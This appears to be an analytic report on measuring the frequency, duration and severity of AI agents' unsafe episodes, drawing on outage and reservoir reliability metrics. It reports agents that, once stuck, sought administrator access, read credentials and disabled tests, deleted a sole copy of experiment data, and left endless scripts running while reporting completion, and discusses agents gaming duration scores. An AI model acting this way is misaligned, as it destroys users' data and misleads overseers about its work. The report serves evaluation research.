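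If a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unsafe answer, sampling ten answers will reveal the problem only about once in 100,000 tests. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a lower bound on the number of answers until the first unsafe one. The method trains a model to predict this number from the prompt, then uses separate prompts to adjust the prediction until the bound holds for a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90%. If every answer to every prompt had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the 90% bound would be 11 answers. The method also works when successive answers influence one another, but the evaluator must decide how many answers to sample for each prompt before seeing any of them.

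*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), the largest of these studies, gave agents 20 steps in which to wait for a large reward or claim a smaller one and end the trial. The trials involved no attacker and no safety rule. Across 84,540 trials with eight models, 17.6% of agents claimed early, including 6.2% at the first step. These figures imply an average hazard of about 0.7% per step over the remaining 19 steps, roughly a ninth of the hazard at the first step.

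The shape of the hazard of claiming differed between models. It was nearly flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, peaked sharply early on for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-3.1, and had both an early and a late peak for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. The odds of claiming at each step were over eight times as high for agents told to act as a child as for those told to act as an adult. Claiming early is a poor stand-in for unsafe behaviour, but these differences show why an evaluator should plot the hazard for each model and condition instead of assuming it is constant.

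### Constant and changing hazards in long tasks

METR measures how often AI agents complete tasks of different lengths, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, has proposed reading these results as a constant hazard, like radioactive decay. On this view, each extra minute of task length carries the same risk of failure. If T is the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is:

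S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

The Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model when parts fail, allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^κ)

The hazard is constant when κ = 1. It falls over time when κ is below 1 and rises when κ is above 1. The table compares the two for a hypothetical agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks.

| Task length | Success with a constant hazard | Success with a falling hazard (κ = 0.6) |
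|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.4% | 96.2% |
| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 24 hours | 0.02% | 5% |

An agent with a falling hazard does worse on short tasks and better on long ones. A developer who knew only the two-hour result could therefore be badly wrong about both one-minute and day-long tasks.

Weibull curves fitted to METR's data tend to have a κ below 1, meaning that the risk of failure falls as the agent works. A mixture of tasks can produce this pattern even if the agent does not become more reliable, as the prompts in Topol's test show. For example, an agent may misunderstand some tasks and fail them early, while its risk on the others stays constant. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of time from the effect of difficulty. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that the risk of failure per step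 rose within its own trials. It is even less clear how the risk of unsafe behavior changes over time, since an agent can fail a task without doing anything unsafe.

All these methods stop measuring at the first failure. In the two-state chain, they estimate a, the chance of entering the unsafe state, but not b, the chance of leaving it. Suppose two agents each have a 1% chance of entering an unsafe state at each safe step. They have the same survival curve, with a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a failure. If the first always recovers at the next step and the second takes 50 steps on average to recover, the first spends 1% of its time in unsafe states in the long run and the second spends 33%.

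The same statistics could measure recovery if the clock started at the first unsafe step and stopped when the agent became safe again. A study of coding agents comes close to this by timing how long they continue after they should have stopped.

### Continuing after the evidence says stop

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took software repair tasks that agents could solve and added obstacles, some of which an agent could not get past without outside help, such as a source folder it had no permission to edit. For each type of obstacle, the researchers defined what an agent would need to see to know it was stuck, then marked the step at which it had seen this. In one trial, the agent reached that point at step 5, then tried to gain administrator access, tried to read protected credentials and disabled a test. It stopped only when it ran out of steps.

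The researchers tested eight models with a limit of 80 steps. They ran each task with and without an extra tool that let the agent hand the problem to a person. Even without this tool, the agent could stop and report that it could not verify its work. The table covers the obstacles that needed outside help.

| Measure | Without the handoff tool | With the handoff tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average step at which the evidence was sufficient | 7.5 | 7.5 |
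| Average tool calls after that step | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Trials that ended within ten steps of the evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Trials that reached a limit | 34% | 7% |
| Trials with an unsafe request after the evidence | 3.9% | 0.7% |

Without the limit, the average would have been higher than 38.9 calls, because a third of the trials stopped only when they reached it. Dividing the average by the share of trials that ended voluntarily gives about 59 calls. That estimate assumes that every agent has the same constant chance of stopping, which is false. An average across all eight models describes few of them well, because the two GPT-5.6 models stopped after 10 or 11 calls on average and never reached the limit, while Kimi K2.5 reached it in at least 73% of trials.

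Unsafe requests included guessing passwords, reading protected credentials and weakening existing tests. Every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected in these trials came after the evidence was sufficient. The evidence arrived so early that most would have come after it by chance, but chance would not explain why none came before it in about 166 trials with an unsafe request. A simpler explanation is that an agent has little reason to guess a password before it meets a locked file. The timing shows that agents turn to unsafe workarounds when ordinary fixes fail, but it is weaker evidence that they understood they should stop.

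Models that persisted longer did not always make more unsafe requests. Without the handoff tool, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped early but made an unsafe request in 4.1% of trials, compared with 3.3% for Kimi K2.5, which usually ran to the limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 also ran to the limit in most trials, yet it made unsafe requests in under 1% of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash had by far the highest rate, at 18%. How long these models continued useless work is therefore a poor measure of their relative safety.

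When a fault was temporary and would have cleared after two failed calls, ten trials with the handoff tool ended too early, without a repair. A developer who rewards quick stopping could therefore produce an agent that gives up on problems it could solve.

This study gives the clearest measurement of persistence here, but it measures how long an agent continues working rather than how long it stays in an unsafe state. Most of the 38.9 calls may have been harmless retries, and the study counts a request as unsafe even if the system refused it. If an agent disables a test at step 30, the study records the request but not how long the test stays disabled.

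### Durations in a live deployment

For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to provoke failures in agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and command-line access. *Agents of Chaos*, the report by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, gives approximate durations for a few of the failures.

| Behaviour | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| An agent mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code | About 6 minutes | The agent resolved the confusion |
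| Two agents kept replying to each other after a researcher told them to | About 1 hour | The agents cancelled the scheduled jobs that kept them replying |
| An agent kept promising to leave a chat server under pressure from a researcher | More than 1 hour | The owner told it that it could stay |
| Two monitoring scripts ran in the background | Not stated | The scripts had no stopping condition |

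A researcher asked an agent to keep checking a file, and the agent started two endless scripts and reported that the setup was complete. These scripts took the least effort to start and could have lasted the longest. When asked about doing the same for ten files, the agent correctly warned that this would waste resources and be hard to stop, but it left the existing scripts running. A log of its messages would show a short, finished task even though a process was still running on the server.

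With one message, the owner ended the dispute about leaving the server, so its duration depended partly on when the owner stepped in. Shapira and colleagues also describe an earlier loop between two agents that alarmed their owner so much that he shut one down. It later emerged that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. Without a record of who acted, an evaluator would have attributed the loop's whole duration to the agents.

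The researchers wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. They also chose cases that illustrated different problems, so the durations in the table should not be averaged or treated as typical.

### Short mistakes with lasting effects

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 trials in software engineering, computer use and science. People marked the first mistake in each trial. In the software engineering and computer use trials, every step is also labelled correct or incorrect. A decision counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution.

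These labels are enough to apply the two-state chain to mistakes. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two.

| Quantity | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a mistake after an incorrect step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Mean length of a spell of mistakes | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Mean spacing between the starts of spells | 35 steps | 21 steps |

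The chain predicts that mistakes make up 4.8% of steps in software engineering and 11.2% in computer use, close to the 4.3% and 10.9% in the labelled data. The spacing between mistakes is harder to interpret because trials averaged only about 30 steps and many contained no mistakes, so it combines gaps within trials that had mistakes with entire trials that had none.

Mistakes therefore cluster, but most spells are short, and their effects last much longer. In the data that Rahman and colleagues released as a benchmark, trials with a mistake continued for about 10 steps from the first mistake in software engineering and 22 in computer use. About 84% of failed trials in the two fields ended on a step that looked correct. An agent may make one wrong assumption and then take a series of sensible steps based on it.

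### Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

In this study, an agent recovers if it makes a mistake but still completes the task. Agents failed to recover in 69.5% of trials with a first mistake, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake. This definition doesn't account for how long recovery takes, so an agent that corrects itself at the next step counts the same as one that takes 50 steps.

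Recovery was about as common whether or not the agent noticed its mistake.

| Field | Recovered after noticing | Recovered without noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 76% | 76% |
| Computer use | 18% | 16% |

Combining results from the two kinds of task would make noticing a mistake look harmful, because most of the agents that noticed one were doing computer-use tasks, where recovery was rare whether or not the agent noticed. The lower recovery rate would come from the kind of task, not from noticing.

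Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the fields to feedback. In software engineering, a failing test can help an agent return to a working solution even if the agent never identifies the original mistake. The agents in computer-use tasks often knew something was wrong but had no comparable test to confirm a fix.

This is plausible, but the result does not prove that noticing is useless. Agents usually noticed a mistake only after an error message appeared, and mistakes that cause error messages may be harder to fix. The researchers also used language models to judge whether the agents had noticed, based on the agents' written reasoning. They describe the finding as directional because the samples were small. A better test would be to tell a random half of the agents about their mistake and compare how many recovered in each half.

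The coding-agent study is a partial test of this kind. Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the handoff tool, so Chen and colleagues added a monitor that pointed out the accumulated evidence and offered a partly completed request for help. When the agent asked for help, the researchers removed the obstacle. Handoffs rose from 16% to 43% of trials, and completed repairs rose from 8% to 22%. The reminder helped here, but it came with a specific action to take and someone who would respond.

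### Recovering from an error is not the same as undoing harm

An agent can complete its task and still leave serious damage behind. In one trial, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished the task, so the benchmark scored the trial as solved.

Rahman and colleagues looked separately for unsafe actions and found 65, mostly overwritten files, deleted data and destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Of the 65, 54% occurred at steps labelled correct, because the labels measured progress on the task, not safety. A recovery rate based on these labels would miss most of the unsafe actions.

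An agent can also undo the harm without completing its task, for example by restoring a deleted database from a backup but never finishing the original work. An evaluator therefore needs to record the two kinds of recovery separately. The safety record should show whether the damaged data, permission or system was restored, when, and by whom.

Duration matters only for the reversible actions, which were about 16, or a quarter of the total, and the audit did not measure how long their effects lasted. The total is also uncertain. The number of trials scored as solved that contained an irreversible, destructive action ranged from 3 to 14, depending on which language model judged the logs.

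### Which quantities researchers have measured

The studies described here cover parts of the drought method, but none measures all four quantities for the unsafe episodes of language-model agents.

| Quantity | Closest measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Calls made after the evidence was sufficient; spells of mistakes; a few clock times from a live deployment | How long unsafe states usually last |
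| Severity | Ranked levels of harm for individual actions | The total harm over an episode |
| Intensity | None | Severity and duration for the same episodes |
| Spacing | A calculated average for spells of mistakes | The time between unsafe episodes |

The closest estimate of how long an unsafe state lasts comes from Dhodapkar and Pishori's results, which imply that agents stay at the "critical" level for an average of 14 steps. However, that is longer than their average trial.

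Automated judges cannot yet reliably locate an agent's first mistake from logs alone. Rahman and colleagues asked six large models to find the first mistake in each failed trial. The best identified the exact step in 27% of software engineering trials and 32% of computer-use trials, and even the smallest average errors were about seven steps. That is large compared with the 10 steps that typically remained after a first mistake in software engineering. A small model that the researchers trained for this task did better than the large ones.

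Checking the environment directly would avoid much of this problem. In the coding-agent sandbox, for example, software could check after every step whether the agent had disabled a test or replaced a protected file, and whether it had since restored it. This would show when each unsafe state began and ended without a judge having to infer it. Chen and colleagues plan to release all 19,371 trial records. Other researchers could then choose which states to track and reconstruct at least some of the durations from the agents' commands.

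## When duration should count in a safety score

One long violation can be worse than many short ones, equally bad, or much less harmful, depending on how harm grows while a violation continues. An evaluator has to consider how harm grows before choosing a score. Agents A and B each left a server open for 50 of 1,000 steps, A in 50 one-step lapses and B in a single block, and either could be the safer agent.

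### How harm grows with time

Suppose the harm from an episode depends only on its length, d. The table gives the total harm from each agent under four rules. The units differ between rules, so totals can be compared only within a row.

| Harm from one episode | Agent A | Agent B | Example | Summary that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for any length | 50 | 1 | Each opening instantly sends a file to a stranger | Number of episodes |
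| d | 50 | 50 | An unneeded cloud server costs the same at every step | Total unsafe time |
| d² | 50 | 2,500 | Errors accumulate, and each keeps doing damage | Number of episodes, with the mean and variance of their durations |
| 1 if d is at least 10, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | An intruder needs ten steps to copy the data | Number of episodes of at least ten steps |

The third rule suits an agent that works with a wrong setting. Suppose it creates one faulty invoice at each step, and each faulty invoice does one unit of harm per step until someone corrects them all. An episode of d steps then causes this much harm:

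1 + 2 + … + d = d(d + 1)/2

For a long episode of d steps, the harm is about d²/2, so doubling the length roughly quadruples it. Average duration is therefore a poor guide to total harm. Twenty-five two-step episodes have the same average as 24 one-step episodes and one 26-step episode, but the sums of their squared durations are 100 and 700.

The first three rules have the form d^β, with β equal to 0, 1 and 2. Under any rule of this form, agent A's total is 50 and agent B's is 50^β, so B does more harm whenever β is above 1. To choose between these two agents, a developer only needs to know whether β is above 1, meaning that an episode twice as long would do more than twice the harm.

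The right rule can be hard to choose because it depends on the attacker as well as the agent. If an intruder has a 1% chance of finding the open server at each step and steals everything immediately, both agents have about a 40% chance of a breach, and only the total time the server is open matters. If the intruder needs another ten steps to copy the data, only agent B can suffer a breach.

Duration matters least for irreversible acts. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database does all the harm in one step and can't delete it again. The time to the first event is then the useful measure, because it shows how early a safeguard has to act. Agent A's first lapse comes at step 20 and agent B's at step 600. If those lapses were deletions, a backup made at step 500 would save agent B's database but not agent A's. Three-quarters of the unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found were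 irreversible, so this case is common. If each act destroys something different, the number of acts matters too.

### Reliability, resiliency and vulnerability

Water engineers have long used separate measures for how often a system fails, how quickly it recovers and how bad its failures are. Hashimoto, Loucks and Stedinger (1982), in *Reliability, Resiliency, Robustness, and Vulnerability Criteria for Water Resource Systems*, define the three measures as follows:

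reliability = P(the system is satisfactory at a given time)

resiliency = P(satisfactory at the next step | unsatisfactory now)

vulnerability = sum over failure states j of s_j × e_j

Here s_j is a score for how bad failure state j is, and e_j is the chance that j is the worst state the system reaches during a failure. Vulnerability is therefore the average score of the worst state reached in a failure.

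For an agent, reliability is 1 minus exposure. Resiliency is the chance of leaving the unsafe state, which is b in the two-state chain. It equals 1 divided by the mean duration. Agents A and B both have a reliability of 95%, but A has a resiliency of 1 and B has a resiliency of 0.02. Vulnerability does not account for how long the peak lasts, unlike severity as defined for droughts.

Hashimoto and colleagues also mention, but do not adopt, an alternative definition of reliability as the chance that no failure occurs within a fixed period. This is the reverse of the any-violation rule.

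Their reservoir example shows what can go wrong when a score only counts failures. The reservoir should release 45 million cubic metres of irrigation water each summer. They calculated the best operating policy for several versions of this penalty, then simulated each policy for 10,000 years:

penalty = (shortage / target)^β

When β is 0, every shortage carries the same penalty, so the total penalty is the number of failed summers. Higher values of β penalise large shortages more heavily. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two results.

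| β used to choose the policy | Summers with a shortage | Average shortage over all summers | Average shortage in a failed summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 6.6% of target | 94% of target |
| 1 | 13% | 2.5% | 19% |
| 2 | 38% | 3.5% | 9% |
| 5 | 81% | 9.1% | 11% |

The policy that minimised the number of failures had about half as many failed summers as the policy with β = 1, but farmers received almost no water in those summers. Once a shortage was unavoidable, a total failure counted no more than a slight one, so the best-scoring choice was to save the water for the next year.

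An any-violation score could create a similar incentive for an agent in training. After the first violation in a trial, further harm would not lower the score, so training would give the agent no reason to limit the damage.

Rewarding quick recovery alone would not have solved the reservoir's problems, so a score for duration also needs a measure of severity. The policy with β = 0 also had very short failures, because the saved water helped end them. When β was 3 or more, failures could last for many years but were often mild. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that realistic policies correspond to a β between 1 and 2.

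### Frequency and duration of power cuts

Electricity suppliers face the same choice between counting failures and timing them, and they publish both. The Rural Utilities Service's *Interruption Reporting and Service Continuity Objectives for Electric Distribution Systems* (2009), a US government guide, gives three standard measures:

SAIFI = customers interrupted / customers served

SAIDI = total duration of all customers' interruptions / customers served

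CAIDI = SAIDI / SAIFI

SAIFI is the number of power cuts an average customer has in a year, SAIDI is the average customer's total time without power in that year, and CAIDI is the average length of a cut. If we replace customers with copies of an agent, these measures become unsafe episodes per copy, unsafe time per copy and the average length of an episode.

Recovery time has no effect on SAIFI, so a supplier could take twice as long to restore power and keep the same score. New England figures in the US Energy Information Administration's table *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State* show why it is useful to measure frequency and duration separately. "Major events" are mostly severe storms and other disasters.

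| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2023 without major events | 2024 without major events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts per customer | 1.398 | 1.382 | 0.944 | 0.951 |
| Minutes per cut | 343.7 | 303.6 | 114.2 | 118.0 |
| Total minutes per customer | 480.5 | 419.6 | 107.8 | 112.3 |

From 2023 to 2024, the number of power cuts fell by 1%, but the total time without power fell by 13%, or about an hour per customer. Excluding major events, customers spent slightly longer without power, so those events account for the whole improvement.

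Suppliers separate major events because a single storm can hide changes in everyday service. The Rural Utilities Service recommends identifying major event days with a statistical threshold based on the supplier's daily totals over the previous five years, so a supplier with a better record has a lower threshold. It asks suppliers to report the time lost on those days separately, along with the overall total.

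An evaluator could similarly separate an agent's ordinary lapses from those during exceptional events, such as a faulty tool update. But leaving the exceptional cases out of the published results would be a mistake. EIA reports that major events left the average US customer without power for nearly nine hours in 2024, compared with about two hours in a typical year from all other causes. A score that excluded major events would have missed about four-fifths of the time without power.

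These measures also ignore interruptions of five minutes or less, as a minimum-duration rule for agents would ignore brief unsafe states. Suppliers can use a separate index to report how often momentary interruptions occur.

### Why average recovery time is a poor guide

Software engineers have more reason to distrust duration. Davidovič argues against mean time to recovery, the average length of an outage, based on simulations that tested whether this average could be used to detect a real improvement.

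*Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) describes how Davidovič took a few hundred real incidents from each company, repeatedly split them into two halves at random, and shortened the incidents in one half. A useful average should usually be lower for the shortened half. Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* gives the results for three companies.

| Result | Company A | Company B | Company C |
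|---|---|---|---|
| Average appeared to get worse | 38% of simulations | 40% | 20% |
| Average appeared to improve by at least 15 minutes | 49% | 50% | 64% |

The improvement worked in every simulation, but a few very long incidents could land in either half and outweigh it. Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. About a third of the time, the average rose even though half the incidents had become shorter.

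The average can also change by chance alone. *MTTR* gives an example with invented data in which each month has 25 outages drawn from the same distribution, with a true mean of 15 minutes. The monthly average was about 12 minutes in month 3, fell below 5 by month 8 and rose sharply in month 12. A manager could easily have praised the team for the decline and blamed it for the rise.

These results are a strong argument against judging an agent's progress by the mean duration of its unsafe states in a small sample, but a weaker one against measuring duration at all. A company has to wait for outages, while an evaluator can run both versions of an agent on the same tasks thousands of times. Customers also care about the total time they spend without a service, however much it varies from month to month.

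Nash's second finding is a bigger problem for using duration as a sign of harm. Across about 7,000 incidents, duration had no meaningful correlation with the severity rating that companies had given. Two companies' incidents showed a correlation, but it was tiny. One of the longest incidents was a 116-hour update of some logs that did not worry the company much.

A severity rating is closer to intensity than to the drought measure, which adds up harm over time. A severe two-hour outage still harms customers more than a one-hour outage of the same severity. Companies may also assign more people to severe outages and end them sooner, which would hide a link between severity and duration. The finding does show that duration can't be used as a measure of severity.

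### Objections to scoring duration

Some of the most harmful acts take only a moment. In a podcast from Google (2026), the engineer Colette Alexander points out that a three-week incident may barely affect a business while a ten-minute one does great damage. An agent that wipes a disk in one step would score very well on a measure based only on duration. Such acts need a separate limit, and often a control that reduces the damage when prevention fails.

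Hashimoto and colleagues give an example from aviation. Airlines tried to stop the DC-10's rear cargo door from coming off in flight, because the sudden loss of pressure could collapse the cabin floor and cut the control cables. A door eventually came off and many people died. Some military aircraft had holes in the floor that let the pressure equalise, so losing the door did not damage the structure. A backup that an agent can't delete serves the same purpose. Duration is still useful for the violations that remain.

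A long episode may reflect an agent's supervisors more than the agent itself. According to the Rural Utilities Service, the average length of a power cut depends mainly on how quickly the supplier responds. Surfing Complexity's *TTR* (2024) notes that a long software outage may be a difficult one that engineers handled well. If a supervisor closes agent B's server after 50 steps, those 50 steps measure the supervisor's attention.

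Who ends an unsafe episode doesn't affect the estimate of harm, because an intruder benefits from 50 steps of open access either way, but it matters a great deal when comparing agents. The evaluator should therefore record who ended each episode and treat a human intervention as the point where observation stopped, not as a recovery by the agent. In a sandbox, the evaluator can also let the episode continue without a supervisor.

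The rules electricity suppliers use to time power cuts would not work well for an AI agent's unsafe states. They measure from when the supplier learns of the cut, through a customer's call or an automatic alert. A violation that nobody noticed would therefore have no recorded duration, although it may be the most dangerous kind.

Long episodes are also rare, so any estimate of their frequency has a wide margin of error. But an evaluator can measure how quickly an agent recovers without waiting for it to fail, by starting trials with the server already open and timing how long the agent takes to close it. Agent B has one episode per 1,000 steps, so collecting 100 episodes would normally take about 100,000 steps. Starting each trial with the server open would reduce that to about 5,000.

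This test can't show how often the agent would have opened the server on its own. The agent may also respond differently to a fault it inherits than to one it caused, perhaps because it treats existing settings as intentional. The evaluator should compare the planted episodes with any available natural ones.

An agent could improve its score by splitting one long violation into several short ones. If agent B closed the server for one step after 25 unsafe steps and then reopened it for another 25, its total under the d² rule would fall from 2,500 to 1,250. Under the ten-step rule, an agent that closed the server at every tenth step would score zero while leaving it open 90% of the time. A rule that joins violations separated by short gaps removes most of this advantage. The rule should sometimes leave part of the advantage in place, since even a brief closure may disconnect an intruder.

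Other scores are at least as easy to manipulate. Agent A could reduce its count of violations from 50 to 1 by opening the server at step 20 and never closing it, leaving it open for 981 steps. Agent B could reduce its mean duration from 50 steps to about 2 by adding 50 one-step openings. Total unsafe time is a useful check on the other measures because it would correctly rise in both cases, and splitting a violation does not change it.

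People respond to similar incentives. Blameless, which sells incident-management tools, warns that employees may misreport data when their bonuses depend on a metric. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, presented at a 2025 conference for reliability engineers, de Vesine argued that average recovery time and raw incident counts create "perverse incentives". An agent could distort its score without intending to deceive anyone, because training that rewards a score can favour whatever behaviour raises it.

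Finally, some rules allow no violations at all, such as a ban on sending patients' records outside a hospital. A count is the right test of whether an agent kept such a rule, because a single violation is a failure however long it lasts. But after a violation, the hospital would need to know how long the records were accessible to work out who might have seen them. If every available agent has broken the rule at least once, duration can also help the hospital choose between them.

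### One combined number or several

A combined number helps a company choose between two agents for a job, and many training methods need a single reward. Loucks (1997) argues in *Quantifying trends in system sustainability* that putting a number on the sustainability of water systems lets planners compare alternatives. A single number fixed in advance also makes it harder for a developer to advertise whichever of five measures looks best.

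The usual objection is that the weights in such a number are arbitrary. This is less serious when the harms have a common unit. Suppose every opening of the server costs $100 to investigate, and any opening of ten steps or more leads to a breach. The costs are:

agent A = 50 × $100 = $5,000

agent B = $100 + cost of a breach

Agent A is the better choice if a breach costs more than $4,900. The company only needs to be confident whether the cost is above or below that figure. When the weights are uncertain, an evaluator can report the value at which the ranking changes and let readers judge for themselves.

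Formulas without a common unit are harder to defend. Water planners sometimes multiply reliability, resiliency and 1 minus vulnerability, after scaling vulnerability to lie between 0 and 1. Consider agent E, which is unsafe in only 0.1% of steps, in episodes that last ten steps on average. If its violations are as deep as agent A's, the vulnerability term is the same for both and can be left out:

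agent A = 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

agent E = 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.0999

Agent A scores more than nine times as high, although it spends fifty times as long in unsafe states and has 500 times as many episodes. The formula gives a large bonus for quick recovery, even to an agent that constantly needs to recover. It is also undefined for an agent that never fails, because there are no recoveries to measure.

The Palmer Drought Severity Index is a well-known example of the same difficulty in drought research. It combines rainfall, temperature and soil data into one number, roughly between −6 and +6. Hisdal and Tallaksen report that Palmer chose the index's categories arbitrarily, using study areas in Iowa and Kansas, and that critics see little scientific meaning in how it defines a drought's intensity, start and end. They also describe a comparison of three indices based on Palmer's model, in which the fastest-responding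 index gave a map of drought frequency that was largely the reverse of the maps from the other two.

Publishing several measures avoids hiding such choices inside a formula. Hashimoto and colleagues favour this approach because it is very hard to specify how even one decision-maker would trade one goal against another, and the result would probably not suit everyone affected. A bank may care most about the longest time an account stays open to outsiders, while a games company may care more about how often an agent interrupts its service. Both can use the same measures even though they would disagree about how to weight them.

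A list of measures can still lead to a clear decision if each measure has its own limit. In 2024, Texas adopted a reliability standard for its power grid with separate limits on the frequency, duration and magnitude of outages caused by supply shortages. A company could likewise reject any agent that has more than one episode per 10,000 steps, any episode over 20 steps or any irreversible deletion. This requires no weights, although someone still has to choose the limits. The drawback is that an agent that barely meets every limit passes, while one that narrowly misses a single limit fails even if it does far better on the rest.

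In a published evaluation, it is better to report the frequency, duration and severity of an agent's violations separately than to combine them into one score, because the evaluator rarely knows where readers will use the agent or how much harm a violation would do there. A company that does know can combine the measures for its own use, but nobody can recover the separate measures from a single score.
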